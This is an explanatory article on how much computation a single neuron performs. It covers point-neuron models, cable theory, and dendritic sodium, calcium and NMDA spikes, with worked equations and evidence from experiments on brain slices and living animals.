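# How much computation a single neuron performs: dendrites, deep-network models and brain compute estimates

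## The neuron as a single summing unit, and why it was doubted

Neurons are the cells that carry and combine signals in the nervous system. Neuroscientists have not settled how much computation a single neuron performs. The simplest models treat it as adding up its inputs and responding if the total is large enough. The most detailed models divide it into hundreds or thousands of electrical compartments and solve equations for each. The difference matters for theories of how brains work and for estimates of how much computing power a machine would need to match a brain.

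### The parts of a neuron

A typical neuron has a cell body, called the soma, and two kinds of extension. The dendrites branch like a tree and receive signals from other neurons. The axon carries the cell's own signal away, sometimes over a long distance. An axon meets the next cell at a synapse. At most synapses, the arriving signal releases a chemical that opens channels in the receiving cell's membrane. Neurons in the brain typically receive thousands or tens of thousands of synapses, according to the review *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* (Stingl, Draguhn and Both, 2024).

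The voltage inside a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts (mV) lower than outside. This difference is the membrane potential. An excitatory synapse moves it towards zero, while an inhibitory synapse usually moves it the other way or opens a leak that weakens excitation passing nearby. If the potential near the start of the axon crosses a threshold, the cell fires a spike, an all-or-nothing pulse of about a millisecond that travels down the axon to the next synapses. A neuron therefore signals to other cells mostly through the timing of its spikes, and one can describe it by its input-output function, which maps the times and places of its synaptic inputs to its output spikes.

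Much of the work on dendrites uses pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cerebral cortex. They have a roughly pyramid-shaped soma, with one long dendrite extending towards the brain's surface and several shorter ones spreading from the base. They are named by the cortical layer that contains the soma, so a layer 5 pyramidal neuron has its soma in the fifth of six layers.

Computation is usually estimated in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. Multiplying each of 10,000 inputs by its own strength and adding up the results takes about 20,000 FLOP. Neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, so a figure in FLOP is the number of operations a computer would need to imitate the cell at a chosen level of detail. Most of the disagreement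 is about which level to choose.

### Three versions of the point neuron

A point neuron is a model that sums all inputs at one place and applies one threshold or nonlinear function, whatever the shape of the cell. The logical version came from McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. Time moves in steps of one synaptic delay, and at each step a neuron either fires or does not:

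output at the next step = 1 if n₁x₁ + n₂x₂ + … > θ and no inhibitory input is active; otherwise 0

Here x₁ is 1 if the first excitatory input fires and 0 if it does not, n₁ is the number of synapses that input makes on the cell, and θ is the threshold. A single active inhibitory synapse prevents the spike. McCulloch and Pitts left out dendrites, placing every synapse on the soma, and assumed that the number of synapses needed to fire the cell did not depend on their position.

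Such a unit with two inputs computes OR if its threshold is low enough for either input to fire it, and AND if the threshold is higher. McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks of these units can realise a broad class of logical expressions, and that several of their physiological assumptions make no difference to the result. For instance, if inhibition only raises the threshold instead of vetoing the spike, one can build another network from vetoing units that gives the same answers, perhaps a few steps later. Their case therefore did not require real neurons to be this simple. But the replacement network may need more units, which matters when estimating the brain's computation, though not for a theory of what networks can compute in principle.

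The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron brings in continuous time. It treats the membrane as a small circuit, with a capacitor that stores charge and a resistor through which the charge leaks away:

τ · dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R · I(t)

V is the membrane potential, V₀ its resting value, I(t) the total input current and R the membrane resistance. The time constant τ, equal to the resistance times the capacitance, sets how quickly the effect of an input fades. When V reaches the threshold, the model produces a spike and resets V to a lower value. For example, a cell might have a resting potential of −70 mV, a threshold of −50 mV and a time constant of 20 milliseconds. A steady current for which R · I is 15 mV raises V only to −55 mV, so the cell never spikes. If R · I is 30 mV, V rises toward −40 mV and crosses the threshold after τ · ln 3, or about 22 milliseconds. If each spike resets V to its resting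 value, the cell fires about 45 times a second. Because the model has a single V for the whole cell, it makes no difference where the current enters.

Neuroscientists commonly trace the integrate-and-fire model to the French physiologist Louis Lapicque, who in 1907 stimulated the sciatic nerves of frogs with electrical pulses lasting a few milliseconds. Abbott (1999), in *Lapicque's introduction of the integrate-and-fire model neuron (1907)*, credited him with the threshold and the reset as well as the circuit. That seems too generous, because Brunel and van Rossum (2007), in *Lapicque's 1907 paper*, found the leaky capacitor in the original but no hypothesis about what the membrane does after a spike. They date the model's present form to the 1960s and credit the theorist Bruce Knight with naming it.

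The perceptron is the version that led towards machine learning. In the network that Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, described, a unit fires if the sum of its excitatory and inhibitory inputs reaches a threshold:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ≥ θ; otherwise 0

Each weight w is the strength of one input, and inhibition is now a negative weight instead of a veto. For example, a unit with weights of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.4 and a threshold of 0.8 does not fire when only the first input is active, because the sum is 0.6. It fires when the first and second are active, which gives 1.1, but not when all three are, which gives 0.7. Rosenblatt's network could learn because activity changed how strongly its units drove the next ones. Rosenblatt (1962) insisted that the perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model", though a knowingly simplified one. The units in today's artificial networks mostly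 keep the weighted sum but replace the hard threshold with a smoother function.

### What one unit cannot compute

Exclusive-or, or XOR, is the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is active. For a single threshold unit to compute it, the weights would have to meet four conditions at once:

| First input | Second input | XOR | Condition on the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
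| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is greater than zero, 2θ is greater than θ, so the last condition fails and no choice of weights meets all the conditions.

Three units can compute XOR: one that fires for "first but not second", one for "second but not first", and one that fires if either of those does. The proof that a single unit cannot compute it also assumes that the unit's output never falls as the sum grows. A unit that fired at a moderate sum but not at a large one could compute XOR alone. XOR is therefore a useful test of whether a cell, or part of one, does more than take a weighted sum and apply a threshold.

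### Why the abstraction looked reasonable

In the early 1950s the point neuron was close to what physiologists could observe. John Eccles and colleagues in Dunedin, New Zealand, had just made their first recordings from inside motoneurons, the spinal cells that drive muscles, with electrodes in the soma. Dendrites were much harder to record from. According to Segev, Rinzel and Shepherd (1995), in *The Theoretical Foundation of Dendritic Function*, the common working hypothesis was that distant dendritic synapses had practically no effect on the cell's output. If only synapses on or near the soma affected the output, one voltage could represent the whole cell.

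The soma by itself can be treated as a single summing unit. Wilfrid Rall, a physicist who had gone to Dunedin to study under Eccles, calculated in 1953 that a voltage change at one spot on a spherical cell evens out over the surface very quickly. The difficulty was with the dendrites. Anatomists had known since Santiago Ramón y Cajal's drawings of the 1890s that dendrites make up most of the surface of most neurons and receive a great many inputs.

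### Rall's argument

When an electrode injects current into the soma, some of it crosses the soma's membrane and the rest flows into the dendrites. The argument depended on the ratio of dendritic to somatic current. Eccles and colleagues worked with a "standard motoneurone", a sphere 70 micrometres across with six unbranched dendrites, each 5 micrometres thick. That gave a ratio of 2.3, so about 70% of the current went into the dendrites.

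Rall thought the dendrites in this picture were too thin. In a paper of 1959 he measured published images of real motoneurons, among them human cells that another researcher had shaken loose from autopsy tissue with glass beads. Using cable theory, the mathematics of current that leaks out of a long thin conductor, he showed that the current a dendrite draws grows with the 3/2 power of its trunk diameter. One trunk of 15 micrometres therefore draws about as much as five trunks of 5 micrometres, and the one cat motoneuron then reconstructed from serial sections had two trunks thicker than that. For typical cells in the sample, the ratio of dendritic to somatic current came to

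ρ ≈ 0.4 · √Rₘ

where Rₘ is the resistance of a square centimetre of membrane, in ohm·cm². Rall's best estimate of Rₘ was 4,000 to 5,000, against the 400 to 600 that Eccles's group used. Allowing for variation between cells, this put the ratio between 21 and 35. On those figures the dendrites take at least 95% of the current.

The same oversight had caused a second puzzle. Voltage at the soma settled quickly after a step of current, which suggested a short time constant, but synaptic potentials faded slowly. Eccles's group inferred that synapses must keep injecting current for longer than previously thought. In 1957 Rall pointed out that current escaping into the dendrites makes the soma settle faster. Fitting a simple exponential curve to the response would then underestimate the time constant by a factor of about two, and the corrected value explained the slow fading without prolonged synaptic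 current.

Eccles resisted for years. Rall acknowledged a weakness in his numbers. The anatomy and the electrical measurements came from different sets of cells, and most of the adult cells in the anatomical sample were human, while the recordings came from cats. The history by Segev and colleagues is also a tribute, with commentaries from Rall's collaborators and friends. But the later estimates they report, between 4 and 25, still imply that at least 80% of the current flows into the dendrites.

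That was enough to reject the idea that a neuron has a single voltage, but not the idea that it computes a weighted sum. If dendrites only conduct, a distant synapse might just have a weaker and slower effect, and a modeller could capture much of that with the weights and some filtering in time. Rall's simulations of 1964, which divided the cell into compartments and so founded the modern biophysical model, showed some departures from simple addition. Neighbouring excitatory inputs had a smaller combined effect than the sum of their separate effects. Activating synapses in order from the tips of the tree towards the soma also produced a higher peak at the soma than activating the same synapses in reverse. These effects are real but fairly mild, and the possibility that dendrites could fire was a more serious challenge to the point neuron.

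### Spikes in the dendrites

A dendritic branch that produces its own spike in effect applies its own threshold before its signal reaches the soma. One neuron might then contain several of the units needed to compute XOR.

In 1958, Eccles, Libet and Young reported electrically active dendrites in motoneurons reacting to injury. In 1961, Alden Spencer and Eric Kandel recorded from pyramidal cells of the hippocampus, saw small, fast jumps in voltage before some full spikes, and attributed these jumps to spikes in the dendrites. Both findings left room for doubt, because the motoneurons were damaged and the hippocampal evidence was indirect, recorded from the soma.

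Firmer evidence came from Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellum, whose dendrites are thick enough in places to insert an electrode. Rodolfo Llinás and Charles Nicholson recorded from inside these dendrites in living alligators in 1971. Llinas and Hess (1976), in *Tetrodotoxin-resistant dendritic spikes in avian Purkinje cells*, then found that dendritic spikes in pigeons persisted in the presence of tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks the sodium channels that produce ordinary spikes. The dendritic spikes were therefore probably not remnants of spikes in the soma.

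Llinás and Mutsuyuki Sugimori largely settled the matter in 1980, using slices of mammalian cerebellum. Because a slice holds still, they could keep an electrode in one dendrite for hours, inject dye to check which cell it belonged to, and change the surrounding fluid. Sodium spikes at the soma spread only passively into the tree and shrank on the way. The dendrites produced their own slower spikes at several sites. These persisted in tetrodotoxin but disappeared when the experimenters removed calcium from the fluid or blocked the calcium channels. Earlier workers had recorded spikes in dendrites but could not tell where they began. Michael Häusser explains in his commentary in *Probing the functional properties of mammalian dendrites* (Hounsgaard and Häusser, 2012) that the separation between sodium spikes at the soma and calcium spikes far out in the tree was convincing evidence that dendrites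 can fire without the soma.

Purkinje cells are not pyramidal neurons, though, and the calcium spikes did not reliably reach the soma. The dendrites fired both spontaneously and in response to stimulation, but they were in slices cut off from the rest of the brain. The experiments showed that a branch can fire, but not how often it does so in a working brain or how that affects the cell's output.

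Since then, researchers have asked how complex the neuron's input-output function is, and how much of that complexity a model must reproduce to do what the neuron does for the brain. Neuroscientists cannot record the whole function from a real cell, as Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* points out. Even the best-known recent answer to the first question therefore compares one model with another, using a deep network trained to imitate a simulated pyramidal neuron. A model could need to reproduce much less than the neuron's full complexity if the circuits around the neuron make little use of the finer detail in its response.

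## How a dendritic tree combines its inputs

A dendrite changes the signals that pass along it even if it never fires a spike. In the simplest case the membrane is passive, so its resistance does not depend on voltage. Real dendrites only approximate this, because some of the channels open at rest respond to voltage. But the passive case can be described by exact equations, which also help explain where a dendritic spike can start and how far it can travel.

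### How a signal shrinks on its way to the soma

The cable equation describes the voltage along a passive dendrite of constant thickness:

λ² · ∂²V/∂x² = τ · ∂V/∂t + V

V is the voltage above rest at distance x and time t, and τ is the same membrane time constant as in the integrate-and-fire model. The left side stands for current arriving along the inside of the dendrite. On the right, the first term is the current that charges the membrane and the second is the current that leaks out through it. The length constant λ sets how far a voltage spreads:

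λ = √[(d/4) · (Rₘ/Rᵢ)]

Here d is the diameter, Rₘ is the resistance of a square centimetre of membrane, and Rᵢ is the resistivity of the fluid inside. Thick dendrites with little leak carry signals furthest. If the voltage is steady and the dendrite is long, the solution is

V(x) = V(0) · e^(−x/λ)

Spruston, Stuart and Häusser (2016), in *Principles of Dendritic Integration*, put the capacitance of neuronal membrane at about 1 microfarad per square centimetre and the most reliable estimates of Rᵢ at 70 to 220 ohm·cm. A dendrite 2 micrometres thick with an Rᵢ of 150 ohm·cm and a time constant of 20 milliseconds, which implies an Rₘ of 20,000 ohm·cm², has a length constant of about 820 micrometres. A steady signal of 10 mV would therefore fall to 5.4 mV after 500 micrometres. If the membrane leaked ten times as much, the length constant would be about 260 micrometres and only 1.4 mV would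 remain. Some synapses are more than 500 micrometres from the cell body, and Spruston (2008) illustrated a pyramidal neuron 1,180 micrometres tall.

The formula assumes an infinitely long dendrite. A real dendrite joins a soma, whose large membrane draws off more current, so the voltage drops more steeply toward the soma. It drops less from the soma to the closed tip of a branch.

Synaptic potentials are also brief, and brief signals shrink more because much of their current goes into charging the membrane. In the same 2-micrometre dendrite, a voltage that oscillates 100 times a second falls to about 20% of its original size over 500 micrometres, while a steady voltage falls to 54%. Researchers have recorded simultaneously from the dendrite and soma of layer 5 pyramidal neurons in brain slices and found that synaptic potentials shrink more than 40-fold between the two. Spruston and colleagues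 think this is an underestimate, because the thinnest branches are too small to record from with an electrode.

Even so, a distant synapse is less than 40 times weaker than one on the soma, because a thin branch has a high input resistance and a given current produces a larger voltage there than at the soma. In a model pyramidal neuron that Spruston and colleagues used as an illustration, the potential from a distant synapse shrank nearly tenfold on its way to the soma, but was only three times smaller there than if the synapse had been on the soma itself. With a membrane ten times leakier, the figures were almost 100-fold and about 20-fold. Some cells also compensate with stronger synapses farther from the soma. Experimenters have found this in parts of the pyramidal neurons of CA1 in the hippocampus, but not in layer 5 of the cortex.

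The time over which inputs can add up varies even more than the distance. In slices, the time constant is about 70 milliseconds in the pyramidal neurons of CA3, a neighbouring region of the hippocampus, and 0.2 milliseconds in the octopus cells of the auditory brainstem, a 350-fold difference.

A weighted sum with filtering in time can still account for both the shrinking and the slowing. It fails when the effect of one input depends on which others are active.

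### Why neighbouring inputs add to less than their sum

A synapse opens channels, and the current through them depends on the difference between the membrane potential and the level towards which the channels pull it. Once one excitatory synapse has depolarised a stretch of dendrite (moved its potential towards zero), that difference is smaller, so a second excitatory synapse in the same place passes less current.

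If the synaptic conductance g stays open long enough for the voltage to settle, the voltage change is

V = E · g / (g + G)

where G is the conductance of the rest of the cell as seen from that point and E is the distance from rest to the synapse's own level, about 70 mV for excitation. If g is a quarter of G, one synapse produces 14 mV. Two together produce 23 mV, not 28. If they sit on separate branches, each has little effect on the voltage at the other, and their contributions add up almost exactly when they meet.

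Spruston and colleagues simulated a version with realistic timing, in which two inputs arrived 20 milliseconds apart and each produced 6 mV at the soma. When both synapses were on the same apical dendrite, the combined peak was 1.40 times that of a single input. When they were on different dendrites, it was 1.55 times, partly because the inputs interfered less with each other and partly because the potential from the apical synapse faded slowly.

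This loss can be useful. Certain auditory neurons in birds help locate sounds by responding only when signals from both ears arrive within 10 to 100 microseconds of each other. Each ear's inputs go to a separate dendrite. London and Häusser (2005), in *Dendritic Computation*, explain that inputs from one ear alone never add up to enough to reach threshold, however many are active, while the contributions of the two dendrites add in full. A point neuron would have trouble distinguishing strong input from one ear from moderate input from both.

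### Inhibition as a veto

Inhibition can produce a much stronger interaction. Many inhibitory synapses pull the membrane towards a level close to its resting potential, so they barely change the voltage by themselves and act mainly through the leak they open. This is shunting inhibition. If h is the inhibitory conductance, the formula becomes

V = E · g / (g + G + h)

In the example above, the excitatory synapse produced 14 mV. Shunting inhibition five times as large as G reduces that to 2.8 mV. This inhibition divides the excitatory signal, whereas a negative weight in a perceptron subtracts from it.

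The location of inhibition determines which inputs it weakens. In simulations of passive dendrites, a shunt at the soma weakens inputs from every branch to a similar degree. A shunt on one dendrite weakens inputs further out on that dendrite, because their current must pass the shunt to reach the soma, but barely affects other dendrites. Inhibition further out than the excitatory synapse has little effect unless both synapses are near the tip of the same branch.

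In the early 1980s, Christof Koch, Tomaso Poggio and Vincent Torre treated this arrangement as a logic gate. If the inhibitory input is strong and lies on the path to the soma, a branch passes current to the soma when the excitatory input is active AND the inhibitory one is NOT. They used such gates in a model of a retinal ganglion cell, which sends visual signals to the brain, to explain how the cell could respond to movement in only one direction. If light moving one way reaches the excitatory input first, the signal gets through before the inhibition arrives. Light moving the other way starts the inhibition first, so the shunt is already open when the excitation arrives.

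Two such branches could compute XOR. On one branch, the first input excites and the second blocks that excitation; on the other, the roles are reversed. The branches' currents add where they join, so the soma receives current if either branch passes it. This arrangement implements the three-unit solution from the previous section within one passive tree. Since most neurons either excite or inhibit all their targets, each input would have to go through an intermediate inhibitory cell to reach the branch it inhibits.

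These gates work only if each synapse is on the right branch and the inputs arrive at the right times. London and Häusser leave open whether dendrites really form networks of logic gates, though they cite one experiment, by Liu (2004), in which inhibition stayed confined to a single branch. In a simulation by Spruston and colleagues, an inhibitory input weakened excitatory potentials but did not veto them. It reduced one that closely followed it by 35%, but a later one by only about 13%, because the inhibitory channels had mostly closed by then.

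### Why order matters in a passive branch

The delay along the cable explains why Rall's 1964 simulations produced a higher peak when synapses fired from the tip inwards. The centre of a brief signal travels at 2λ/τ, or about 80 micrometres per millisecond in the 2-micrometre dendrite, so it takes about 6 milliseconds to cover 500 micrometres. The two potentials coincide at the soma if the far synapse fires 6 milliseconds before one at the soma, but if it fires 6 milliseconds after, they arrive 12 milliseconds apart and the peak is lower.

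A passive dendrite always favours the inward order, as *Dendritic heterosynaptic plasticity arises from calcium-based input learning* notes, so it cannot learn to prefer the reverse. The order changes the peak of the response but, apart from mild interactions between neighbouring synapses, not the total charge that reaches the soma. A weighted sum with a suitable time filter for each synapse would show the same preference.

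### Four active events

Spikes normally start in the axon, partly because its sodium channels are densely packed, at about 40 times the density in the soma by one estimate for cortical pyramidal neurons. Dendrites have fewer sodium channels and higher thresholds, but a strong local input can still set off a dendritic spike before the axon responds. The table gives typical values for pyramidal neurons, with durations mostly from *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026).

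| Event | Main current | Usual trigger | Size | Duration | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium spike | Sodium | Fast, nearly simultaneous input to one branch | Large in the branch, often under 20 mV at the soma | A few milliseconds | Mostly its own branch |
| Back-travelling spike | Sodium | An ordinary spike in the axon | Full size at the soma, shrinking with distance | A few milliseconds | Much of the tree, often not the far tips |
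| Calcium spike | Calcium | Strong input high on the apical dendrite | Large in the apical dendrite | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds | Apical dendrite, often with a burst of spikes at the axon |
| NMDA spike | Sodium and calcium through NMDA receptors | Clustered input that releases glutamate | 40 to 50 mV in the branch | 50 to 100 milliseconds | About 30 micrometres |

### Sodium spikes and the problem of branch points

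Experimenters have triggered sodium spikes in CA1 dendrites in hippocampal slices with short pulses of current or with glutamate, the transmitter at most excitatory synapses. They deliver the glutamate by uncaging, which uses a flash of light to free it from an inactive compound at a chosen spot. Tetrodotoxin abolishes these spikes, which shows that they depend on sodium channels.

A sodium spike often fails to reach the soma. Its current has to charge every branch it enters, and by Rall's 3/2-power rule thick branches draw much more of it than thin ones. At a branch point, the geometric ratio compares what lies ahead with the branch that the spike comes from:

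geometric ratio = sum of (diameters ahead)^(3/2) / (diameter behind)^(3/2)

A ratio above 1 hinders the spike, and a high enough ratio stops it. If a 2-micrometre trunk splits into two 1-micrometre branches, a spike coming in along one branch has to charge both the trunk and the other branch, which gives a ratio of 3.8. A spike going outwards along the trunk has a ratio of only 0.7. The tree therefore carries spikes outwards more easily than inwards.

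A spike in one thin branch may spread beyond it if a neighbouring branch is also firing or if synapses have already depolarised that neighbour, while inhibition makes failure more likely. A sodium spike therefore acts more like a large, fast input whose effect depends on the rest of the tree than like the output of an independent unit. However, dendritic spikes travel reliably to the axon in the mitral cells of the olfactory bulb and in pyramidal neurons of CA2, another part of the hippocampus.

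### The spike that travels back

In 1994, Greg Stuart and Bert Sakmann reported simultaneous recordings from the soma and apical dendrite of layer 5 pyramidal neurons in brain slices from young rats. Wherever they injected current, the spike started at the axon and spread back into the dendrites. It shrank with distance but stayed larger than it would have been with passive spread alone, because sodium channels along the dendrite boosted it. Purkinje cell dendrites do not boost spikes this way.

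How far the spike travels depends on the cell and its recent activity. In CA1 neurons, the spike is either large or small beyond about 300 micrometres from the soma, with few intermediate cases, so it probably tends to fail at a critical point. Each spike leaves some dendritic sodium channels inactive for several hundred milliseconds, which weakens the spikes that follow. Depolarising input to the dendrite helps the spike spread, and inhibition limits how far it spreads.

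The returning spike also affects later inputs. The channels that open during a spike shunt current near the soma, and in layer 5 neurons a single spike can reduce a potential arriving from the basal dendrites by up to 80%. Potentials from distant or slow inputs shrink less. A real cell can therefore retain some charge in its far branches after it fires, whereas the reset in an integrate-and-fire model erases the contribution of every input.

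### The calcium spike of layer 5

The long apical dendrite of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron has a second zone where spikes can start, near its main branch point about 500 to 650 micrometres from the soma. Strong input there opens voltage-gated calcium channels and sets off a broad calcium spike, which can make the axon fire a burst of spikes. Human cortical neurons also have a different kind of calcium spike, which can compute XOR within one branch.

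Matthew Larkum, Julius Zhu and Bert Sakmann showed in 1999 that a back-travelling spike makes the calcium spike much easier to trigger. They placed one electrode in the soma and another high on the apical dendrite of a neuron in a brain slice. In a recording that London and Häusser reproduce, a dendritic current of 1.1 nanoamperes, shaped like a synaptic current, hardly affected the soma. A short pulse at the soma produced one spike. Together they set off a calcium spike and several spikes at the axon. Triggering a calcium spike without the pulse at the soma took 2 nanoamperes, so the back-travelling spike lowered the required current by 45%. In a biophysical model built to reproduce the effect, the required current fell from 1.7 to 0.6 nanoamperes, or by 65%.

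The cell therefore responds to coincident input at its top and its base. In the cortex, the basal dendrites receive mostly sensory signals, while the upper apical dendrite receives mostly feedback from other areas. Hu and colleagues suggest that the mechanism associates a sensory signal with its context, and that the cell fires a burst when the two match. This is plausible, but the slice experiment did not test it, because the currents came from electrodes rather than from synapses carrying sensory and feedback signals. Inhibition can also prevent, delay or shorten a calcium spike, so the outcome in a working circuit depends on the activity of inhibitory cells.

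Input to the apical dendrite has little effect when the soma is silent and a large effect just after the soma spikes. A single threshold on a weighted sum cannot reproduce this behaviour, but two units joined in a loop, one for the soma and one for the apical dendrite, could capture much of it.

### NMDA spikes and clustered inputs

At most excitatory synapses, glutamate opens two main kinds of receptor. AMPA receptors open quickly, close within milliseconds and are largely indifferent to voltage. NMDA receptors stay open for much longer, but at the resting potential a magnesium ion blocks the channel. Depolarisation drives the magnesium out. In 1990, Craig Jahr and Charles Stevens described the fraction of the conductance left unblocked with a formula that many biophysical models still use:

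B(V) = 1 / (1 + ([Mg²⁺] / 3.57) · e^(−0.062 V))

V is now the actual membrane potential in millivolts, and [Mg²⁺] is the magnesium concentration outside the cell in millimoles per litre. At 1 millimole per litre, the unblocked fraction is about 4% at −70 mV, 14% at −50 mV and 36% at −30 mV. Between −70 and −30 mV, the pull on incoming ions weakens by more than half, but the unblocked fraction grows eightfold, so the current more than triples. Each synapse that depolarises the branch increases the current through neighbouring synapses, which depolarises the branch further.

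A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Consider a short piece of dendrite resting at −70 mV, a few milliseconds after its synapses have fired, when the AMPA current has mostly faded. Suppose that each synapse's NMDA conductance, if fully unblocked, would equal one fifth of the leak of that piece of dendrite. The voltage settles where the leak balances the NMDA current from n synapses:

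V + 70 = −0.2 · n · B(V) · V

| Active synapses on the branch | Depolarisation | Simple multiple of the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.7 mV | 3.7 mV |
| 10 | 9.3 mV | 7.4 mV |
| 15 | 23 mV | 11 mV |
| 20 | 43 mV | 15 mV |

Twenty synapses active together on one branch produce nearly three times the summed depolarisation of four separate groups of five. Five synapses on their own branch depolarise it by only 3.7 mV, which leaves the magnesium block mostly in place. In a passive dendrite, by contrast, neighbouring inputs produce less together than the sum of their separate effects. The response in this sketch steepens as synapses are added, but it has no sharp threshold. Depending on the conditions, NMDA current in a real dendrite can boost a potential gradually, hold the branch at either of two voltages, or produce a full spike.

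In 2000, Jackie Schiller and colleagues reported such spikes in the thin basal dendrites of layer 5 pyramidal neurons in brain slices. When they activated neighbouring inputs together, the branch produced a local spike that changed the voltage at the soma by about 6 mV for about 64 milliseconds. NMDA receptors carried at least 80% of the charge. Calcium rose only in the activated segment, as expected, because NMDA receptors need glutamate as well as depolarisation. Unlike sodium and calcium spikes, these spikes therefore cannot renew themselves where no synapse has released glutamate.

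According to *Extrasynaptic Glutamate Receptor Activation as Cellular Bases for Dynamic Range Compression*, the first evidence for the jump from a small potential to a spike came from electrodes in the soma. Later experiments detected the jump in the dendrite and the soma at the same moment, and also with tetrodotoxin in the fluid. Farinella, Gleeson and colleagues (2011) note in *Synaptic integration and NMDA spikes in a layer 5 pyramidal neuron model* that experimenters have triggered NMDA spikes in all the main classes of cortical pyramidal neuron in brain slices.

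Electrical stimulation of real synapses can also produce this amplification, as uncaging does. *NMDA spikes mediate amplification of inputs in the rat piriform cortex* describes recordings from 48 neurons in the part of the cortex that handles smell. As the stimulus grew stronger, the response at the soma rose in proportion up to an average of 14 mV, then jumped to a spike of 27 mV. APV, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, removed the jump, so the response was proportional again. In uncaging experiments on other cortical pyramidal neurons, blocking sodium and calcium channels weakened the amplification, while blocking NMDA receptors could abolish it.

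*Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* found that 19 simultaneous inputs along a 20-micrometre stretch of a basal dendrite were enough to trigger an NMDA spike in a simulated human pyramidal neuron. With fewer than 10, AMPA receptors still produced most of the voltage change. The number needed depends on where the synapses are. Input resistance is higher towards the tip of a branch, so each input there causes more depolarisation and removes more of the magnesium block of NMDA receptors. Consistent with this, uncaging experiments found stronger amplification near the tip than near the base.

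The inputs also have to be close together in time. According to Spruston and colleagues, inputs spread out in time or scattered over the tree sum roughly linearly. Whether NMDA spikes matter to the cell's output therefore depends on how often the brain delivers clustered, nearly simultaneous input, which experiments on brain slices cannot measure. If such input is common, each branch could sum its own inputs and apply its own nonlinear function to the total, as in two-layer models of the pyramidal neuron.

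Dendritic spikes also change where inhibition works best. In a model by Albert Gidon and Idan Segev (2012), inhibition on the far side of a cluster of excitatory synapses was better at preventing a spike than inhibition on the side nearer the soma. Once the spike had started, inhibition nearer the soma was better at stopping its spread, and this is also the more effective location in a passive dendrite.

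### Order in a single branch

Tiago Branco, Beverley Clark and Michael Häusser tested Rall's prediction in 2010, in slices of rat cortex. They used a laser to uncage glutamate at one synapse after another along a single dendrite of a pyramidal neuron, from the tip inwards or from the base outwards. The synapses and the intervals were the same in both directions. The inward order produced a 31% larger response at the soma, which could decide whether the cell fired. A later paper, *Synaptic input sequence discrimination on behavioral timescales mediated by reaction-diffusion chemistry*, puts the difference at about 40% for sequences lasting around 40 milliseconds.

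Rall's cable delay explains little of this. In a branch 1 micrometre thick, with the same membrane values as before, a signal covers 100 micrometres in less than 2 milliseconds, which is negligible in a sequence lasting 40 milliseconds. The larger cause was again the NMDA receptor. An inward sequence begins near the tip, where each input produces a large local voltage, so the receptors lose their block early and later inputs add to a dendrite that is already depolarised. An outward sequence begins where the same input has less effect. The experimenters also built a biophysical model of a layer 2/3 pyramidal neuron, archived in ModelDB as *Dendritic Discrimination of Temporal Input Sequences (Branco et al. 2010)*. The model's sensitivity to order also depended on NMDA receptors. According to Stingl and colleagues, the effect requires more than three neighbouring synapses.

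In separate slice experiments, *Generation of directional selectivity by individual thin dendrites in neocortical pyramidal neurons* found that inward sequences produced responses about 1.5 times as large as outward ones. The ratio rose to about 2.1 when the experimenters added inhibition near the base of the dendrite, before the outward sequence but after the inward one. Koch, Poggio and Torre proposed a similar arrangement for the retina, though here the inhibition strengthened a preference that the branch already had.

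In both sets of experiments, the laser delivered a perfectly ordered sequence to a cell that received little other input. A neuron in an active brain has thousands of other synapses opening and closing, which makes its membrane leakier and its voltage less steady. Xiao, Yadav and Jayant (2024), in *Probing multiplexed basal dendritic computations using two-photon 3D holographic uncaging*, partly reproduced these conditions by stimulating several basal branches of layer 5 neurons, both in quiet cells and in cells artificially put into a state like that in a living brain. They found that the branches' nonlinear responses still helped shape the pattern of spikes at the soma.

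## What dendrites do in living animals

In a brain slice, the experimenter decides which synapses fire together. The constant background activity in a living brain could make dendritic spikes either rarer or more common. It makes the membrane leakier, which weakens the effect of any one group of inputs, but its steady excitation also partly relieves the magnesium block on NMDA receptors. *Dendritic Spikes in Sensory Perception* reports that in simulations by Farinella and colleagues, background input like that in a living brain allowed NMDA spikes to start without clustered inputs and made them better at triggering spikes at the soma.

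### Dendritic spikes and sensory tuning

Many neurons in the visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle, a property called orientation tuning. In 2013, Spencer Smith and colleagues attached electrodes to the dendrites of layer 2/3 pyramidal neurons in lightly anaesthetised and awake mice while the animals viewed striped patterns. The patterns triggered bursts of dendritic spikes. The spikes came at high rates only when the stripes were at the neuron's preferred orientation, as Goetz, Groen and colleagues (2015) note in *Synaptic input patterns triggering local dendritic spikes in vivo*. Smith's group then suppressed the spikes, either by making the membrane potential more negative or by filling the cell with a drug that blocks NMDA receptors from the inside. Both treatments made the voltage at the soma less selective for orientation. The drug stayed inside one cell, so it left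 the rest of the circuit intact.

Maria Lavzin, Jackie Schiller and colleagues had used the same two treatments in 2012 on layer 4 neurons of the barrel cortex, which receives signals from a rodent's whiskers. These neurons respond most when a whisker bends in a particular direction. The NMDA receptors amplified responses to that direction more than responses to others. According to *Can NMDA Spikes Dictate Computations of Local Networks and Behavior?*, the recordings came from anaesthetised mice, and the dendrites combined inputs from the thalamus and other cortical cells into NMDA spikes that reflected the whisker's angle.

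In both studies, the experimenters interfered with the dendrites and measured the effect at the soma, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. The results show that NMDA receptors sharpen tuning. It is less clear that the sharpening requires separate spikes in separate branches, because an NMDA current that grows gradually with depolarisation would also favour the strongest input. Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo* that Smith's group didn't record the voltage of the dendrite and the soma at the same time. The evidence that the spikes began in the dendrite comes from separate calcium imaging of the soma and from the statistics of the spikes.

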